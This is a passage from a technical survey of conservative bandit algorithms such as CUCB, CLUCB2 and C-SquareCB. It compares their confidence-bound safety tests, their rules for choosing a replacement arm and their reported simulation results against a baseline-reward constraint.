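This already bounds the past reward as a total. The same θ must apply to every play, so the test doesn't combine the worst case for one action with an incompatible worst case for another. The square root is at most about √m, so the slack is of order σ√(dm), ignoring logarithms.

For separate arms, zᵀV⁻¹z is close to the total number of plays however the learner divides them. If the learner plays all arms equally, the ellipsoid gives about the same slack as the sum of separate bounds. If one arm has nearly all the plays, the separate bounds give less slack, because β still contains the factor √d. Cheng avoids this by replacing the d-fold logarithm in β with log(det V/λ^d), which stays small when most of the plays are in one direction.

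### The √d saving and the constants

The martingale bound applies unchanged to linear rewards because it uses only the received rewards, not the features. Its slack is of order σ√m, smaller than the ellipsoid's by a factor of √d.

The linear simulations of Garcelon and colleagues use d = 100, σ = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, with features and θ* of length at most 1. After 1,000 exploratory plays, the ellipsoid subtracts up to about 133 from the estimated total. W(S) is about 33, including 13 from the second term, which normal noise doesn't require. The ratio of 133 to W(S) is about 4, or 6.7 without the second term. The ratio is below √d = 10 mainly because the martingale bound has the larger logarithm.

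The tighter bound doesn't always reduce regret. In the linear problem where CLUCB2 had its smallest advantage over CLUCB, the martingale bound alone brought no significant improvement. Garcelon and colleagues suggest that CLUCB's bound already partly accounts for the correlation between actions. The martingale bound did reduce regret on average across all their linear problems.

In theory, too, the improvement is modest. Both papers limit the number of baseline plays by looking at the last failed test, as Wu and colleagues did for CUCB. Let c = σ + √λB, and let μ_l be the lowest mean reward of the baseline, which may vary from round to round. Leaving out logarithms, Garcelon and colleagues compare these limits on αμ_l times the number of baseline plays:

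- CLUCB: 114 d²c²/(αμ_l)
- CLUCB2: 48 d²c²/(αμ_l)

The second limit rounds up a more detailed one, 10(σ+dc)/√(αμ_l) + 32(σ+dc)²/(αμ_l).

Two details make this comparison less favourable to CLUCB2. First, the original limit for CLUCB has Δ_l + αμ_l in the denominator, where Δ_l is the baseline's smallest gap, but the comparison sets Δ_l to zero. With the gaps of the running example, Δ_l + αμ_l is three times αμ_l, so CLUCB's constant is effectively 38 instead of 114, and its limit is the lower of the two. CLUCB2's proof can't use the gap in the same way because CLUCB2 sometimes plays an arm other than the UCB arm. Second, the lemma in the appendix has 2σ where the comparison has σ. When noise makes up most of c, this raises CLUCB2's leading constant to about 128, which is above CLUCB's 114.

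A sharper proof would achieve part of the reduction in the constant without any change to CLUCB. The existing proof bounds the slack by adding up a separate term for each past play, which gives order d√m, but the formula for the smallest value shows that the slack of the total is only of order √(dm). Neither 114 nor 48 measures how often the algorithms play the baseline.

### Why the order of the regret stays the same

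CLUCB's regret bound is of order d√n, plus a cost of conservatism that doesn't grow with the run length n. CLUCB2 has a bound of the same order. With Δ_h as the baseline's largest gap, the theorem for CLUCB2 gives, leaving out logarithms,

σd√n + Δ_h d²(√λB + σ)²/(αμ_l)²

with probability at least 1−δ. (The paper on CLUCB uses the name CLUCB2 for another algorithm, which handles an unknown baseline.)

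The test still values the proposed action at its lowest reward in the ellipsoid, which brings back √d, although in a much smaller term. Garcelon and colleagues use this to explain the remaining dependence on d, but that is not why the order of the regret stays the same. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single proposed play can add at most 1 to the shortfall, however uncertain its reward is. In their proof, the proposed action's lower bound drops out at an early step and leaves only a constant.

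The factor d² comes from the past plays themselves. The learner picks actions because they might be good, and some turn out to be worse than the baseline. Over m exploratory plays, the proof limits this real loss to order d√m. Baseline plays have to cover the loss plus the slack, while each exploratory play also brings an allowance of αμ_l. The largest possible shortfall is therefore the maximum of an expression of the form

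C d√m + slack − αμ_l m.

Without any slack, the maximum is C²d²/(4αμ_l), which is of order d². The ellipsoid's slack adds a term in √(dm) and the martingale bound's slack adds a term in √m, but neither changes that order. This kind of analysis would therefore give order d² even for the exact test.

Uncertainty about the proposed action matters more at the start. In the running example, it causes the nine baseline plays before the algorithm first tries a new arm.

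### Totals from regression predictions

An ellipsoidal confidence set requires linear rewards. For a neural network or another flexible model, nobody has a practical confidence set that is sure to contain the true reward function. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) calls this an obstacle for algorithms that enforce safety in every round. The cumulative constraint is easier in this respect because it only requires a bound on the total prediction error.

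Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) use this fact in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*. They work with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the learner's total expected cost must stay below (1+α) times the baseline's. A regression method, called an oracle, predicts the cost of each action and updates its model after every exploratory play. They assume that the true cost function belongs to the class of models the oracle can fit. They also assume a known upper bound Reg(m) on the oracle's own regret, which is its total squared error over m predictions minus that of the best model in the class.

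Their algorithm C-SquareCB draws an action at random, giving higher probability to actions with low predicted costs. It plays the action if

predicted costs + known baseline costs + 16√(m(Reg(m) + log(4/δ))) ≤ (1+α) × the baseline's total cost.

The predicted costs include the proposed action and all m past exploratory rounds. For each past round, the algorithm averages the predictions over all actions, weighting each action by its probability of being drawn in that round.

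The square-root term bounds the total prediction error. Let e_s be the difference between the predicted and the true mean cost in exploratory round s. The oracle's guarantee implies that, with high probability, the sum of e_s² is at most of order Reg(m) + log(1/δ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of m errors is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the squared errors over 1,000 rounds add up to 10, the total error is at most √(1,000 × 10) = 100. The learner can use this bound without knowing which predictions were wrong or in which direction.

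For a linear model, good regression methods have a Reg(m) of order d log m. The correction is then of order √(dm), the same as the ellipsoid's slack and √d times larger than the martingale bound's. Using received costs would avoid this factor of √d. Deb and colleagues note that this would be an easy way to guarantee safety, but say it doesn't let them control the number of baseline plays. CLUCB2 doesn't have this difficulty, because optimism limits how much its exploration can lose. For C-SquareCB, a separate lemma in their paper limits the regret of the exploratory plays, which looks like what the same argument would need. The obstacle may therefore come from the chosen proof rather than from using received costs.

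The printed constant is also too large for short runs. With δ = 0.01 and Reg(m) = 1, the smallest value the paper allows, the correction after m = 1,000 exploratory rounds is about 1,340, but the learner can't have lost more than 1,000 in reward over those rounds. The printed test has no cap, but a learner could cap the estimated past loss at m, just as CUCB sets negative lower bounds to zero.

Conservatism adds regret of order K(Reg(T) + log(1/δ))/(αy_l(Δ_l + αy_l)) to C-SquareCB, where T is the run length and y_l is the baseline's lowest cost. Unlike the regret conservatism adds to CLUCB, this can grow with T, through Reg(T). For neural networks that meet the paper's conditions on width and training, it grows only with log T. On six classification datasets with 5,000 rounds each, C-SquareCB had less regret than the conservative linear algorithm. The two algorithms use different models and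 explore in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety test.

In their later work on dueling bandits, Deb and colleagues use the same method with logistic loss instead of squared error. They also train the oracle on baseline rounds by showing the baseline next to another option. This algorithm also returns to the baseline only a finite number of times if the oracle's regret grows slowly enough.

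### Newer confidence sequences

Statisticians have developed sharper bounds, called time-uniform confidence sequences, that hold at all sample sizes at once. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) summarises the main constructions. Howard and colleagues build the sequences by "stitching", which resembles Garivier's peeling, or by averaging over a family of martingales. For bounded rewards, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use betting strategies, in which a gambler bets against a proposed mean and gains wealth if that mean is wrong.

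The noise in the received total is a martingale, so a stitched bound could replace W(S) directly, reducing the 2 log S in ℓ to a double logarithm. For S = 10,000 and δ = 1/10,000, replacing ℓ with CUCB's narrower ψ would shrink the main term by about a fifth. Methods that adapt to the observed variance could tighten the bound further when rewards vary little, and they don't require a known σ.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of stitched or betting-based confidence sequences in a bandit with a baseline constraint. The closest experiment is Cheng's comparison of fixed and revised values for past plays, described earlier. The revised version can bound the total reward from all past plays at once, using a time-uniform ellipsoid for linear rewards with five features. Each simulated run had 20 earlier observations and 200 rounds, with α = δ = 0.05.

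When the earlier observations covered a variety of actions, bounding the past reward as a whole reduced the share of baseline rounds from 19.4% to 0.5%. The average reward rose from 1.056 to 1.061 times the baseline's, almost the same as for linear UCB without a safety test. When the earlier data came only from the baseline, the share of baseline rounds fell much further, but the reward reached only 1.019 times the baseline's, compared with 1.027 for linear UCB without the test. The experiment didn't include the martingale bound on received rewards.

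## Which arm to play when the proposed arm fails the test

The UCB arm passes the test more often with a tighter bound on past reward, but the learner still needs another arm to play when the UCB arm fails. CUCB always plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest an alternative in Remark 4 of their paper, and Garcelon and colleagues use a different one in CUCB2 and CLUCB2.

### Three rules

Write ξ_t(a) for the lower bound on the budget that would result from playing arm a in round t. If ξ_t(J) ≥ 0 for the UCB arm J, all three rules play J. Otherwise:

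- The baseline rule (CUCB) plays arm 0.
- The lower-bound rule (Remark 4) plays the arm with the largest lower end λ_i, where λ_0 = μ_0.
- The safe-UCB rule (CUCB2 and CLUCB2) computes ξ_t(a) for every other arm and keeps those with ξ_t(a) ≥ 0. It plays the one with the highest upper end, or the baseline if none of these upper ends reaches μ_0.

The lower-bound rule leaves the baseline only for an arm whose lower end is at least μ_0. If the intervals hold, that arm adds at least αμ_0 to the true budget, as the baseline would, and its regret is no higher. It therefore needs no safety test of its own. (Remark 4 says this is true "if F does not occur", but F is the event that all intervals are valid, so the remark must mean that F does occur.)

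The safe-UCB rule takes more risk because it can play an arm that may be worse than the baseline, as long as the budget covers the possible loss.

### One round with four arms

Garcelon and colleagues sketch a case in which the three rules choose three different arms. The numbers below illustrate it, with μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Arm 1 was added recently, so the learner has little data on it. The learner's lower bound on its current budget is 0.10, so an arm passes if the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 0.35.

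| Arm | Interval | Budget bound if played | Test | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (UCB arm) | 0.20 to 0.95 | −0.15 | fails | none |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.05 | passes | safe-UCB rule |
| 3 | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.17 | passes | lower-bound rule |
| 0 (baseline) | 0.50 exactly | 0.15 | not needed | baseline rule |

Playing the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget and gives no information. Arm 3 adds at least 0.07, but the learner already knows its mean fairly precisely. Arm 2 could change the budget by anything from −0.05 to +0.35, and its reward is much more informative. A confidence interval has half-width w after about L/w² plays, so one more play reduces w by about w³/(2L). Since w is 0.20 for arm 2 and 0.06 for arm 3, playing arm 2 narrows its interval about 37 times as much as playing arm 3 narrows arm 3's.

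Arm 1 passes once the budget bound reaches 0.25. If every reward equals its arm's average so far, this takes three plays of the baseline, three of arm 2, or two of arm 3. Arm 2 matches the baseline because each new play also raises the value the learner gives to arm 2's earlier plays. One more play raises the lower bound on arm 2's total reward by about 0.50, the average minus w/2, although the test counted that play as only 0.40.

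The safe-UCB rule can also do worse than playing the baseline. If arm 2's true mean is 0.42, each play of arm 2 reduces the true budget by 0.03 and adds 0.08 more regret than a baseline play.

### When the rules start to differ

In the running example, the three rules make the same choices for about the first 1,280 rounds. This uses CUCB's test with the narrower width and assumes, as before, that every average equals its true mean. Until the better arm has 48 plays, every alternative has a lower confidence bound of zero, so they all pass the test or all fail it.

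In this calculation, the lower-bound rule always chooses the same arm as CUCB. The better arm's lower confidence bound reaches 0.5 only after about 1,790 plays, but CUCB's last failed test comes when that arm has been played about 630 times. A smaller α delays the last failed test, but not by enough to change this. The rule starts to choose differently when there are more poor arms, for example ten instead of three with α = 0.01.

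By a rough calculation, the safe-UCB rule reduces the number of baseline plays from 3,450 to about 1,450. Once the better arm has about 200 plays, each further play raises the budget bound, so the learner can build the budget with that arm while the poor arms are failing the test. The example favours the rule, because the arm that passes while others fail is the best one. The next section covers simulations with noisy rewards.

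### The constant-factor argument

Wu and colleagues recommend using the lower-bound rule in practice but say it improves on CUCB by at most a constant factor. They call the proof tedious and give two intuitive arguments instead.

One is that CUCB is already nearly optimal in the worst case, which says nothing about easier sets of arms.

The other concerns the first failed test at which some arm's lower confidence bound is at least μ_0, which is when the two rules first differ. UCB plays all arms about equally often until it has enough data to reject them. By that round, every other arm i has therefore been played at least on the order of min(L/Δ_i², n) times, where n is the number of plays of the most-played arm. Soon afterward, each arm either has a lower confidence bound above μ_0 too or has been played 4L/Δ_i² times, after which UCB stops proposing it. The failed tests then end, so CUCB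 takes at most a constant factor longer to stop playing the baseline.

This argument assumes that the learner started with no data and that UCB chose all the exploratory plays, which would have kept the arms' upper confidence bounds nearly equal. The assumption fails in the four-arm example because arm 1 arrived late, and the lower-bound rule helps immediately there. Data from before the run, or arms with very different amounts of noise, could have the same effect.

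### Three events and the "never worse" argument

Garcelon and colleagues sort the rounds into three events:

- E1: the UCB arm passes, and the learner plays it.
- E2: the UCB arm fails, and the learner plays another arm that passes.
- E3: the learner plays the baseline.

Under CUCB, only E1 and E3 can occur. In linear simulations with the third-best arm as the baseline, E2 made up 38.7% of CLUCB2's first 5,000 rounds.

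An E2 round can help in two ways. If the arm's upper confidence bound is at least the best arm's mean, the play counts as ordinary UCB exploration. If the arm has a higher mean than the baseline, the round adds less than Δ_0 to the regret, even if it yields no useful information.

An arm worse than the baseline does more harm, but the comparison with μ_0 limits how often the learner can play it. If the learner plays arm a in an E2 round, its upper end is at least μ_0, so with separate arms μ_a is at least μ_0 − 2√(L/T_a). The regret in that round is therefore at most

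Δ_0 + 2√(L/T_a).

The square-root terms add up to the usual UCB bound. The remaining term is Δ_0 times the number of rounds in which the UCB arm failed the test, and the last-failed-test argument limits that number. The regret bound therefore has the same order as CUCB's.

Garcelon and colleagues can guarantee in this sense that the rule is "never worse than CUCB". The argument holds only if the intervals are valid and the baseline mean is known, and it compares worst-case guarantees, not the regret on each set of arms. The upper end of the interval for an arm of mean 0.4 can stay above a baseline of 0.5 for up to 400L plays, while UCB would stop proposing the arm after about 100L. In an unlucky run, the safe-UCB rule could therefore have more regret than CUCB.

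The proof also can't show an improvement, because it counts at least Δ_0 of regret for every E2 round, as if the learner had played the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that helpful E2 rounds happen often enough to reduce regret.

They describe a case where the rule clearly helps. The second-best arm has no noise and the learner's intervals account for each arm's variance, so the learner soon has an almost exact estimate of this arm's mean. The other arms are too noisy to both pass the test and look better than the second-best. Whenever the best arm fails the test, the learner therefore plays the second-best arm instead of the baseline. But the lower-bound rule would make the same choice, so the case shows an advantage only over CUCB.

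In Cheng's simulation, one learner fell back to the baseline less often but earned slightly less. This doesn't contradict the "never worse" argument, because Cheng's selection rule uses the baseline only when no other action passes the test. It can therefore play an action whose upper confidence bound is below the baseline's mean, which the safe-UCB rule excludes.

### How the rule interacts with slack

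A tighter test raises the budget bound for a given history, so more arms pass. The rule determines how the learner uses them. For the four arms above, the choices are:

| Budget bound before the round | Arms that pass | Baseline rule | Lower-bound rule | Safe-UCB rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

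Under the baseline rule, reducing the slack has no effect until the UCB arm passes the test. Under the safe-UCB rule, it helps sooner, because the rule switches from the baseline to arm 3 and then to arm 2 as the bound rises.

In the top row, the safe-UCB rule plays the baseline even though the confidence intervals show that arm 3 is better. The test rejects arm 3 only because the confidence bounds on past plays are loose. Accepting every arm whose lower confidence bound is at least (1−α)μ_0, regardless of the budget bound, corrects this. If the intervals hold, such an arm can't reduce the true budget, which is already nonnegative.

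No rule helps with arms the learner has never tried, so the nine opening baseline plays at α = 0.1 remain.

### Why the oracle can lose

The oracle version of CUCB has no slack, but it uses the baseline rule. Suppose the true means in the four-arm example are 0.30 for arm 1, 0.60 for arm 2 and 0.58 for arm 3. Each play of arm 1 reduces the true budget by 0.15. When no budget is left, the oracle version needs three baseline plays before it can play arm 1 again, and these add 0.3 to the regret. A learner using the safe-UCB rule can build the same true budget with one play of arm 2, which adds no regret.

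That learner may wait longer before it can play arm 1, because its test has slack, but the wait adds little regret if it plays a good arm in the meantime. An exact test reduces the number of rounds in which the UCB arm fails, while a better rule for choosing the replacement arm reduces the regret in each of those rounds. The oracle version has higher regret when the better rule saves more than the exact test does, as can happen when the baseline is far from optimal and the learner has already identified a better arm.

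If the oracle version combined its exact test with the safe-UCB rule, it would also avoid getting stuck on the same proposal at α = 0, because it could play the better arm when a poor one failed the test.

### Mixing safe and exploratory choices in one action

A single play can sometimes be both safe and informative. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2019) studies actions made up of K items, such as a list of ten recommended films. An action's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, and the learner observes each item's reward separately. It can therefore test a new film by putting it in a list of trusted ones.

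Katariya and colleagues apply their constraint to every action. It must be possible to pair the action's items with those of the default list so that at most a fraction α of them are worse than their partners. This is meant to stop a learner from occasionally showing a user ten terrible films, which Wu and colleagues' cumulative constraint allows. The per-action constraint doesn't limit how bad the permitted items are, though, so α has a different meaning than it does in Wu and colleagues' constraint.

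Their algorithm, iUCB, works in cycles. When the default items' means are known, each cycle has three steps:

1. Choose the best feasible set of K items according to their upper bounds. This is the decision set.
2. Choose the best set again, using the known means for default items and lower bounds for all others. This is the baseline set.
3. Play S = 1/α actions. Each one replaces a different αK items of the baseline set with their partners from the decision set.

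With ten films and α = 0.1, a cycle consists of ten lists, each formed by exchanging one film in the baseline set for one from the decision set. The method requires every such exchange to produce a permitted list. This is true when any ten films are allowed. It is also true when each list needs one film from each of ten genres, provided films are exchanged within their genre.

The first step is ordinary UCB, and the second applies the lower-bound rule to single items. The learner must update the baseline set, because if it kept filling most of each list with the original default films, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds unless those films were already optimal.

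iUCB explores more slowly than an unconstrained algorithm. It needs S actions to observe the whole decision set, which an unconstrained algorithm observes in one, so iUCB's regret bound is larger by a factor of about S. Katariya and colleagues tested iUCB on 200 films from the MovieLens dataset, with the 11th to 20th most popular films as the default list. Allowing one new film per list instead of five raised S from 2 to 10, but the regret did not quite double. An unconstrained algorithm broke the one-film constraint more than 16,000 times in 500,000 rounds, and iUCB never did. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) extends the approach to items described by features, again with a constraint in every round.

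Deb and colleagues use a similar idea in dueling bandits, where users compare two options. Showing the baseline against itself would be safe but uninformative, because the user would choose at random. Their constraint counts only the better of the two options, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. When the proposed pair fails, their algorithm for linear utilities pairs the baseline with the promising option that makes the most informative comparison. The uncertainty about that comparison is at least half as large as for the rejected pair, so the learner still gains much of the information the rejected pair would have provided, while adding to its budget.

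Exploring during safe rounds matters even more when the constraint applies to each round separately, because the learner can't carry a budget over from earlier rounds. If it already knows the baseline's mean, the learner gains no information from playing the baseline again, and no other action becomes safe. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) proposes playing a conservative action designed to be both safe and informative until the learner has explored enough, then playing the most optimistic action in the safe set.

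## Measured distance from the exact test

CUCB and CUCB2 have regret bounds of the same order, so we can't tell from them which algorithm does better on ordinary arms. Wu et al. and Garcelon et al. both ran simulations, but only Garcelon et al. included the exact test.

### CUCB against algorithms without a test

Wu and colleagues ran CUCB on the five arms of the running example, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point. They plotted regret divided by the number of rounds, which is 0.1 for a learner that always plays the baseline. In one set of simulations they held n at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1, and in the other they held α at 0.1 and varied n up to 100,000. Both sets used δ = 1/n.

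At α = 0, CUCB never explores, so its regret per round must be 0.1. At α = 1, the required reward is zero and every test passes. In between, CUCB's regret grows relative to UCB's as α shrinks. The paper gives no values for the curves, but in the earlier idealised calculation for α = 0.1, regret per round is about 0.05 for CUCB and about 0.018 for the exact test.

As n grows, CUCB becomes nearly as good as UCB. This supports the theorem's claim that the constraint adds a nearly fixed amount of regret, but it doesn't show that the amount is small, because any fixed amount becomes negligible when divided by a large enough n. In the idealised calculation, baseline plays add 0.035 regret per round over 10,000 rounds, but would add only about 0.004 per round over 100,000, even though δ = 1/n widens the intervals.

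CUCB had only slightly more regret when it also had to learn μ_0. BudgetFirst, which plays the baseline for a fixed opening phase and then runs UCB, did badly except near α = 1. With R_worst = 2√(KnL), as before, it would play only the baseline for all 10,000 rounds unless α were above 0.34, and even at α = 0.9 its opening phase would last about 3,800 rounds. (The paper says BudgetFirst must build a large budget "even when α is nearly zero", but it must mean nearly one, since every safe learner needs a large budget when α is small.)

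The fourth algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, has no safety test at all. It is a relative of UCB that lets the user set a target B_i for each arm, limiting how much reward the learner loses compared with always playing that arm. The targets can't all be small. Lattimore proves that a worst-case loss of B against one arm forces a loss of at least order nK/B against some other arm. Wu and colleagues set

B_i = √(nK) + K/(αμ_0) for each alternative, and B_0 = nK/B_i for the baseline.

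B_0 is always below αμ_0 n, the total the learner may lose over the run, because B_0 would equal αμ_0 n if B_i did not include the √(nK) term. At α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the permitted loss is 500, B_0 is about 143 and the other targets are 280. The algorithm meets these targets only in expectation and up to constant factors.

In his simulations, Lattimore found that Unbalanced MOSS did better than ordinary MOSS when a favoured arm was the best arm and worse otherwise. In the running example, the favoured arm is the baseline, which isn't the best arm, yet Unbalanced MOSS still did better than CUCB. The gap between them doesn't measure the performance lost by testing safety with confidence bounds, because Unbalanced MOSS has to meet the constraint only in the final round and explores by a different rule.

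### An early disagreement about the choice of arm

A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked why CUCB doesn't play the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the test. That rule is essentially safe-UCB, which Garcelon and colleagues adopted four years later. Wu and colleagues replied that it would satisfy the constraint but might not build enough budget to explore other arms. They preferred the lower-bound rule, although they reported that its improvements over CUCB in further simulations were "very modest". They promised to include those results, but the published experiments section doesn't contain them.

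### Ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1

Garcelon and colleagues tested both rules on 70 generated problems, each with ten arms that pay 0 or 1 (Bernoulli arms). They drew the arms' means uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75. The fourth-best arm was the baseline, α was 0.05 and δ was 0.01. They ran each algorithm 40 times on every problem. They report a run length of one million rounds, but the axis of their published plot ends at 100,000.

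For means drawn this way, the baseline's mean averages 0.57 and its gap averages 0.14. A typical baseline play therefore adds 0.14 to the regret but only 0.028 to the budget.

The next table shows how much each combination of test and replacement rule reduced CUCB's regret on one of the 70 problems. The columns give the arm the learner plays when the UCB arm fails the test.

| Safety test | Baseline | Highest lower bound | Safe-UCB rule |
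|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 0% (CUCB) | no figure given | 12% |
| Martingale bound on the total | 43% | no figure given | more than 51% (CUCB2) |
| Exact | no figure given (oracle version) | not run | not run |

Garcelon and colleagues describe the safe-UCB rule as much more effective than the lower-bound rule, which fits the "very modest" gains Wu and colleagues had reported. The failure Wu and colleagues feared did not occur on this problem.

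The two changes work almost independently. If each removed the same percentage of regret with or without the other, together they would remove 50%, and the measured reduction is slightly larger. The safe-UCB rule removes 12% of CUCB's regret on its own and about 8% when added to the martingale bound. For separate arms, the tighter martingale bound therefore accounts for most of the gain.

In the running example, either change alone would reduce total regret by about 40%, according to the idealised figures. The martingale bound achieves nearly this reduction on the Bernoulli problem, but the safe-UCB rule, which the example favours, does not.

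The percentages are shares of CUCB's total regret, not of its distance from the exact test. The oracle version's regret can't be below zero, so CUCB2 must have covered more than 51% of that distance. If the oracle version had 30% of CUCB's regret, CUCB2 would have covered about 73% of the distance. Garcelon and colleagues say only that CUCB2 gets much closer to the oracle version.

Better bounds can't remove all of the remaining distance, because the oracle version uses an arm's true mean even before it first plays that arm. Garcelon and colleagues didn't run the intermediate learner described earlier, which would have shown how much of the distance comes from this early access to the means.

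### How they chose the problem

Garcelon and colleagues reported that CUCB2 reduced CUCB's regret by 51% on the problem where the percentage reduction was smallest. CUCB2 had less regret on all 70 problems, and the average result was close to the best one, so 51% is probably an underestimate for problems of this kind.

The 43% and 12% come from a problem chosen by the result of the full method, so either change alone could do better or worse on a typical problem. The distance to the oracle version could also be unusually large or small on this one.

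The description of the experiment omits which width function CUCB used and what variance was assumed in the martingale bound. In the idealised running example, changing the width function changes the number of baseline plays by a factor of about 2.5, as much as the martingale bound does. Part of the 43% could therefore come from unequal widths rather than from bounding the total reward as a whole.

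The appendix also plots each algorithm's true budget and notes that better algorithms end with larger budgets. This must be so, because

budget after t rounds = t(μ* − (1−α)μ_0) − regret,

where μ* is the best arm's mean. The order of the budgets is just the order of the regrets reversed. What the budget plots add is safety. UCB's budget is negative in the early rounds, while Garcelon and colleagues report that the conservative algorithms never broke the constraint.

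However, 40 runs are too few to check δ = 0.01 on a single problem. Cheng points out that 256 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.16%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the limit for 40 runs is about 7%. Pooling all 2,800 runs lowers it to about 0.1%, but that limit applies only to the average failure rate across the problems.

### Linear rewards

The linear experiment has 30 actions with 100 features each. Garcelon and colleagues drew the features and the weight vector θ* at random, added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and made the sixth-best action the baseline. They again used α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. They ran each of 70 problems 40 times and showed results for the problem where CLUCB2 gained least.

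On that problem, the safe-UCB rule alone reduced CLUCB's regret by 38%, as much as the full method did. The two algorithms with the new rule match the oracle version according to the main text and outperform it according to the appendix. They can outperform it because the oracle version keeps the baseline rule. An algorithm that combines the exact test with the safe-UCB rule would be a fairer reference, but it is one of the missing entries in the table above.

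The results averaged over all the linear problems resembled those for Bernoulli arms, so whether the choice of arm matters most for linear rewards depends on the problem.

The design is also an odd test of a linear algorithm, because random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a reward from one action gives the learner very little information about the other 29. But CLUCB's confidence ellipsoid must still be large enough for 100 unknown weights. After 1,000 plays of an action with a feature vector of length 1, CLUCB's confidence interval for that action is about ±0.13, compared with ±0.024 from the simple union bound for 30 separate arms, scaled to the same noise.

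The oracle version uses the same wide intervals to choose its proposals, so it keeps exploring poor actions for a long time and has to offset their losses with baseline plays. This probably increases the value of a better replacement rule. An algorithm that ignored the features and treated the actions as separate arms might have done better than all the versions tested, but the experiment doesn't include one.

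### Joke ratings

The third experiment uses Jester, a dataset of 73,421 people's ratings of 100 jokes. Garcelon and colleagues kept 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them. They summarised the ratings with 35 features per joke and a matching set of weights for each user. In each run, the learner must find a new user's favourite joke. The baseline is the user's tenth-favourite joke, α is 0.01 and a run lasts 100,000 rounds.

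CLUCB2 had less than half of CLUCB's regret across 100 randomly chosen users with five runs each. This is the best evidence that the improvement isn't limited to randomly generated arms, because the differences between jokes come from real preferences.

The rewards are still simulated. Each one is the rating predicted from the features plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the linear model is exactly right and the noise level is known. Real ratings would violate both assumptions to some extent, and the confidence bounds might then fail with probability greater than δ. The learner is also given the baseline's mean, a new user's true average reward from one particular joke, which a real recommender would have to estimate.

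The plot has no oracle version, so it shows how much CLUCB2 improves on CLUCB but not how much further the exact test would reduce regret.

### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the comparison with the exact test, though later studies vary some conditions that Garcelon and colleagues kept fixed.

Both of their experiments with linear rewards used a noise level of 0.1. Cheng varied the noise in a setting with an unknown baseline and 200 rounds per run. One learner checks a lower bound on the total reward, much as CLUCB does, and plays the most promising action that passes. When the earlier data covered many kinds of action and the candidates differed widely, this learner earned 1.401 times the baseline's reward at a noise level of 0.1, compared with 1.415 for linear UCB without a safety test. At a noise level of 0.3, the figures were 1.175 and 1.377. The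 learner's gain over the baseline fell from 97% of linear UCB's gain to 46%, which suggests that experiments with little noise can understate how much reward is lost to safety tests.

Cheng also found almost no benefit from choosing among all the actions that pass the safety test. With less varied candidates, a noise level of 0.3 and the same kind of earlier data, the learner fell back on the baseline in 81.1% of rounds, compared with 81.6% when it could play only the UCB action or the baseline. This result shows that the benefit of the new rule depends on the setting. It doesn't contradict the 38% reduction, because these learners are not exact copies of CLUCB or CLUCB2.

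*Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021), which studies ordered lists of recommendations, counts exploratory and baseline rounds separately. A larger allowed loss led to more exploration and less regret. A better baseline led to less exploration but still reduced regret, because each baseline round lost less reward. The number of baseline plays is therefore a poor measure of how much reward is lost to the safety constraint when the baselines differ.

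In experiments on dueling bandits, Deb and colleagues found that safety added the most regret when α was small and there were many options. When α was at least 0.05, or there were only ten options, one of their conservative algorithms matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart, and it never broke the constraint. They tuned the widths of the confidence bounds on separate runs, choosing the settings with the least regret among those that satisfied the constraint. Such tuning can remove much of the slack in a safety test, but if the tuned widths are narrower than the proofs require, the guarantee no longer covers the algorithm they ran.

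## When the baseline's value must be estimated too

So far, the learner has usually known the baseline's mean, μ_0. When the baseline is newer, the learner has to estimate μ_0 from the same data as everything else. This affects both sides of the constraint, because μ_0 determines both the reward from baseline plays and the reward the constraint requires.

### A test that works without μ_0

Wu and colleagues change CUCB in two places. They give the baseline a confidence interval like any other arm's. With U_0 as the upper end of that interval, the lower bound on the budget becomes

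ξ′_t = T_1λ_1 + … + T_Kλ_K + λ_J − ((1−α)t − T_0) U_0.

The T_0 past baseline plays contribute T_0 μ_0 toward the (1−α)t μ_0 that the constraint requires. The test subtracts this contribution before applying any confidence bound, so the other arms must supply the remaining ((1−α)t − T_0)μ_0.

If this number is positive, a higher μ_0 makes the constraint harder to meet, so the test must use the upper end of the interval. If it is zero or negative, the baseline plays meet the constraint on their own, whatever μ_0 is, and any arm is safe to play. The formula then values the surplus baseline plays at U_0, which can overstate the true budget, but this is harmless because no term is negative and the test correctly passes. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* uses the same two-case argument for lists of recommendations.

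Not knowing μ_0 does not hurt the learner in the opening rounds. At α = 0.1, nine baseline plays meet the requirement for ten rounds whatever the value of μ_0. The learner therefore first explores in round 10, as before, and still needs 36 baseline plays to try all four alternatives of the running example.

The extra baseline plays come later, when the learner relies on rewards from other arms to meet a requirement it can't calculate exactly. In the idealised calculation with the narrower width, baseline plays rise from 3,450 to about 4,500, and regret over 10,000 rounds rises from about 505 to about 600.

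Having to estimate the baseline's value hardly changes the regret bound. In Theorem 5 of Wu and colleagues, the leading constant in the penalty is 7 instead of 6, which raises the published penalty for the running example from about 5,400 to about 6,300. The bound also gains a term of 4L/Δ_0 for learning the baseline's mean, a term that ordinary UCB's bound also has.

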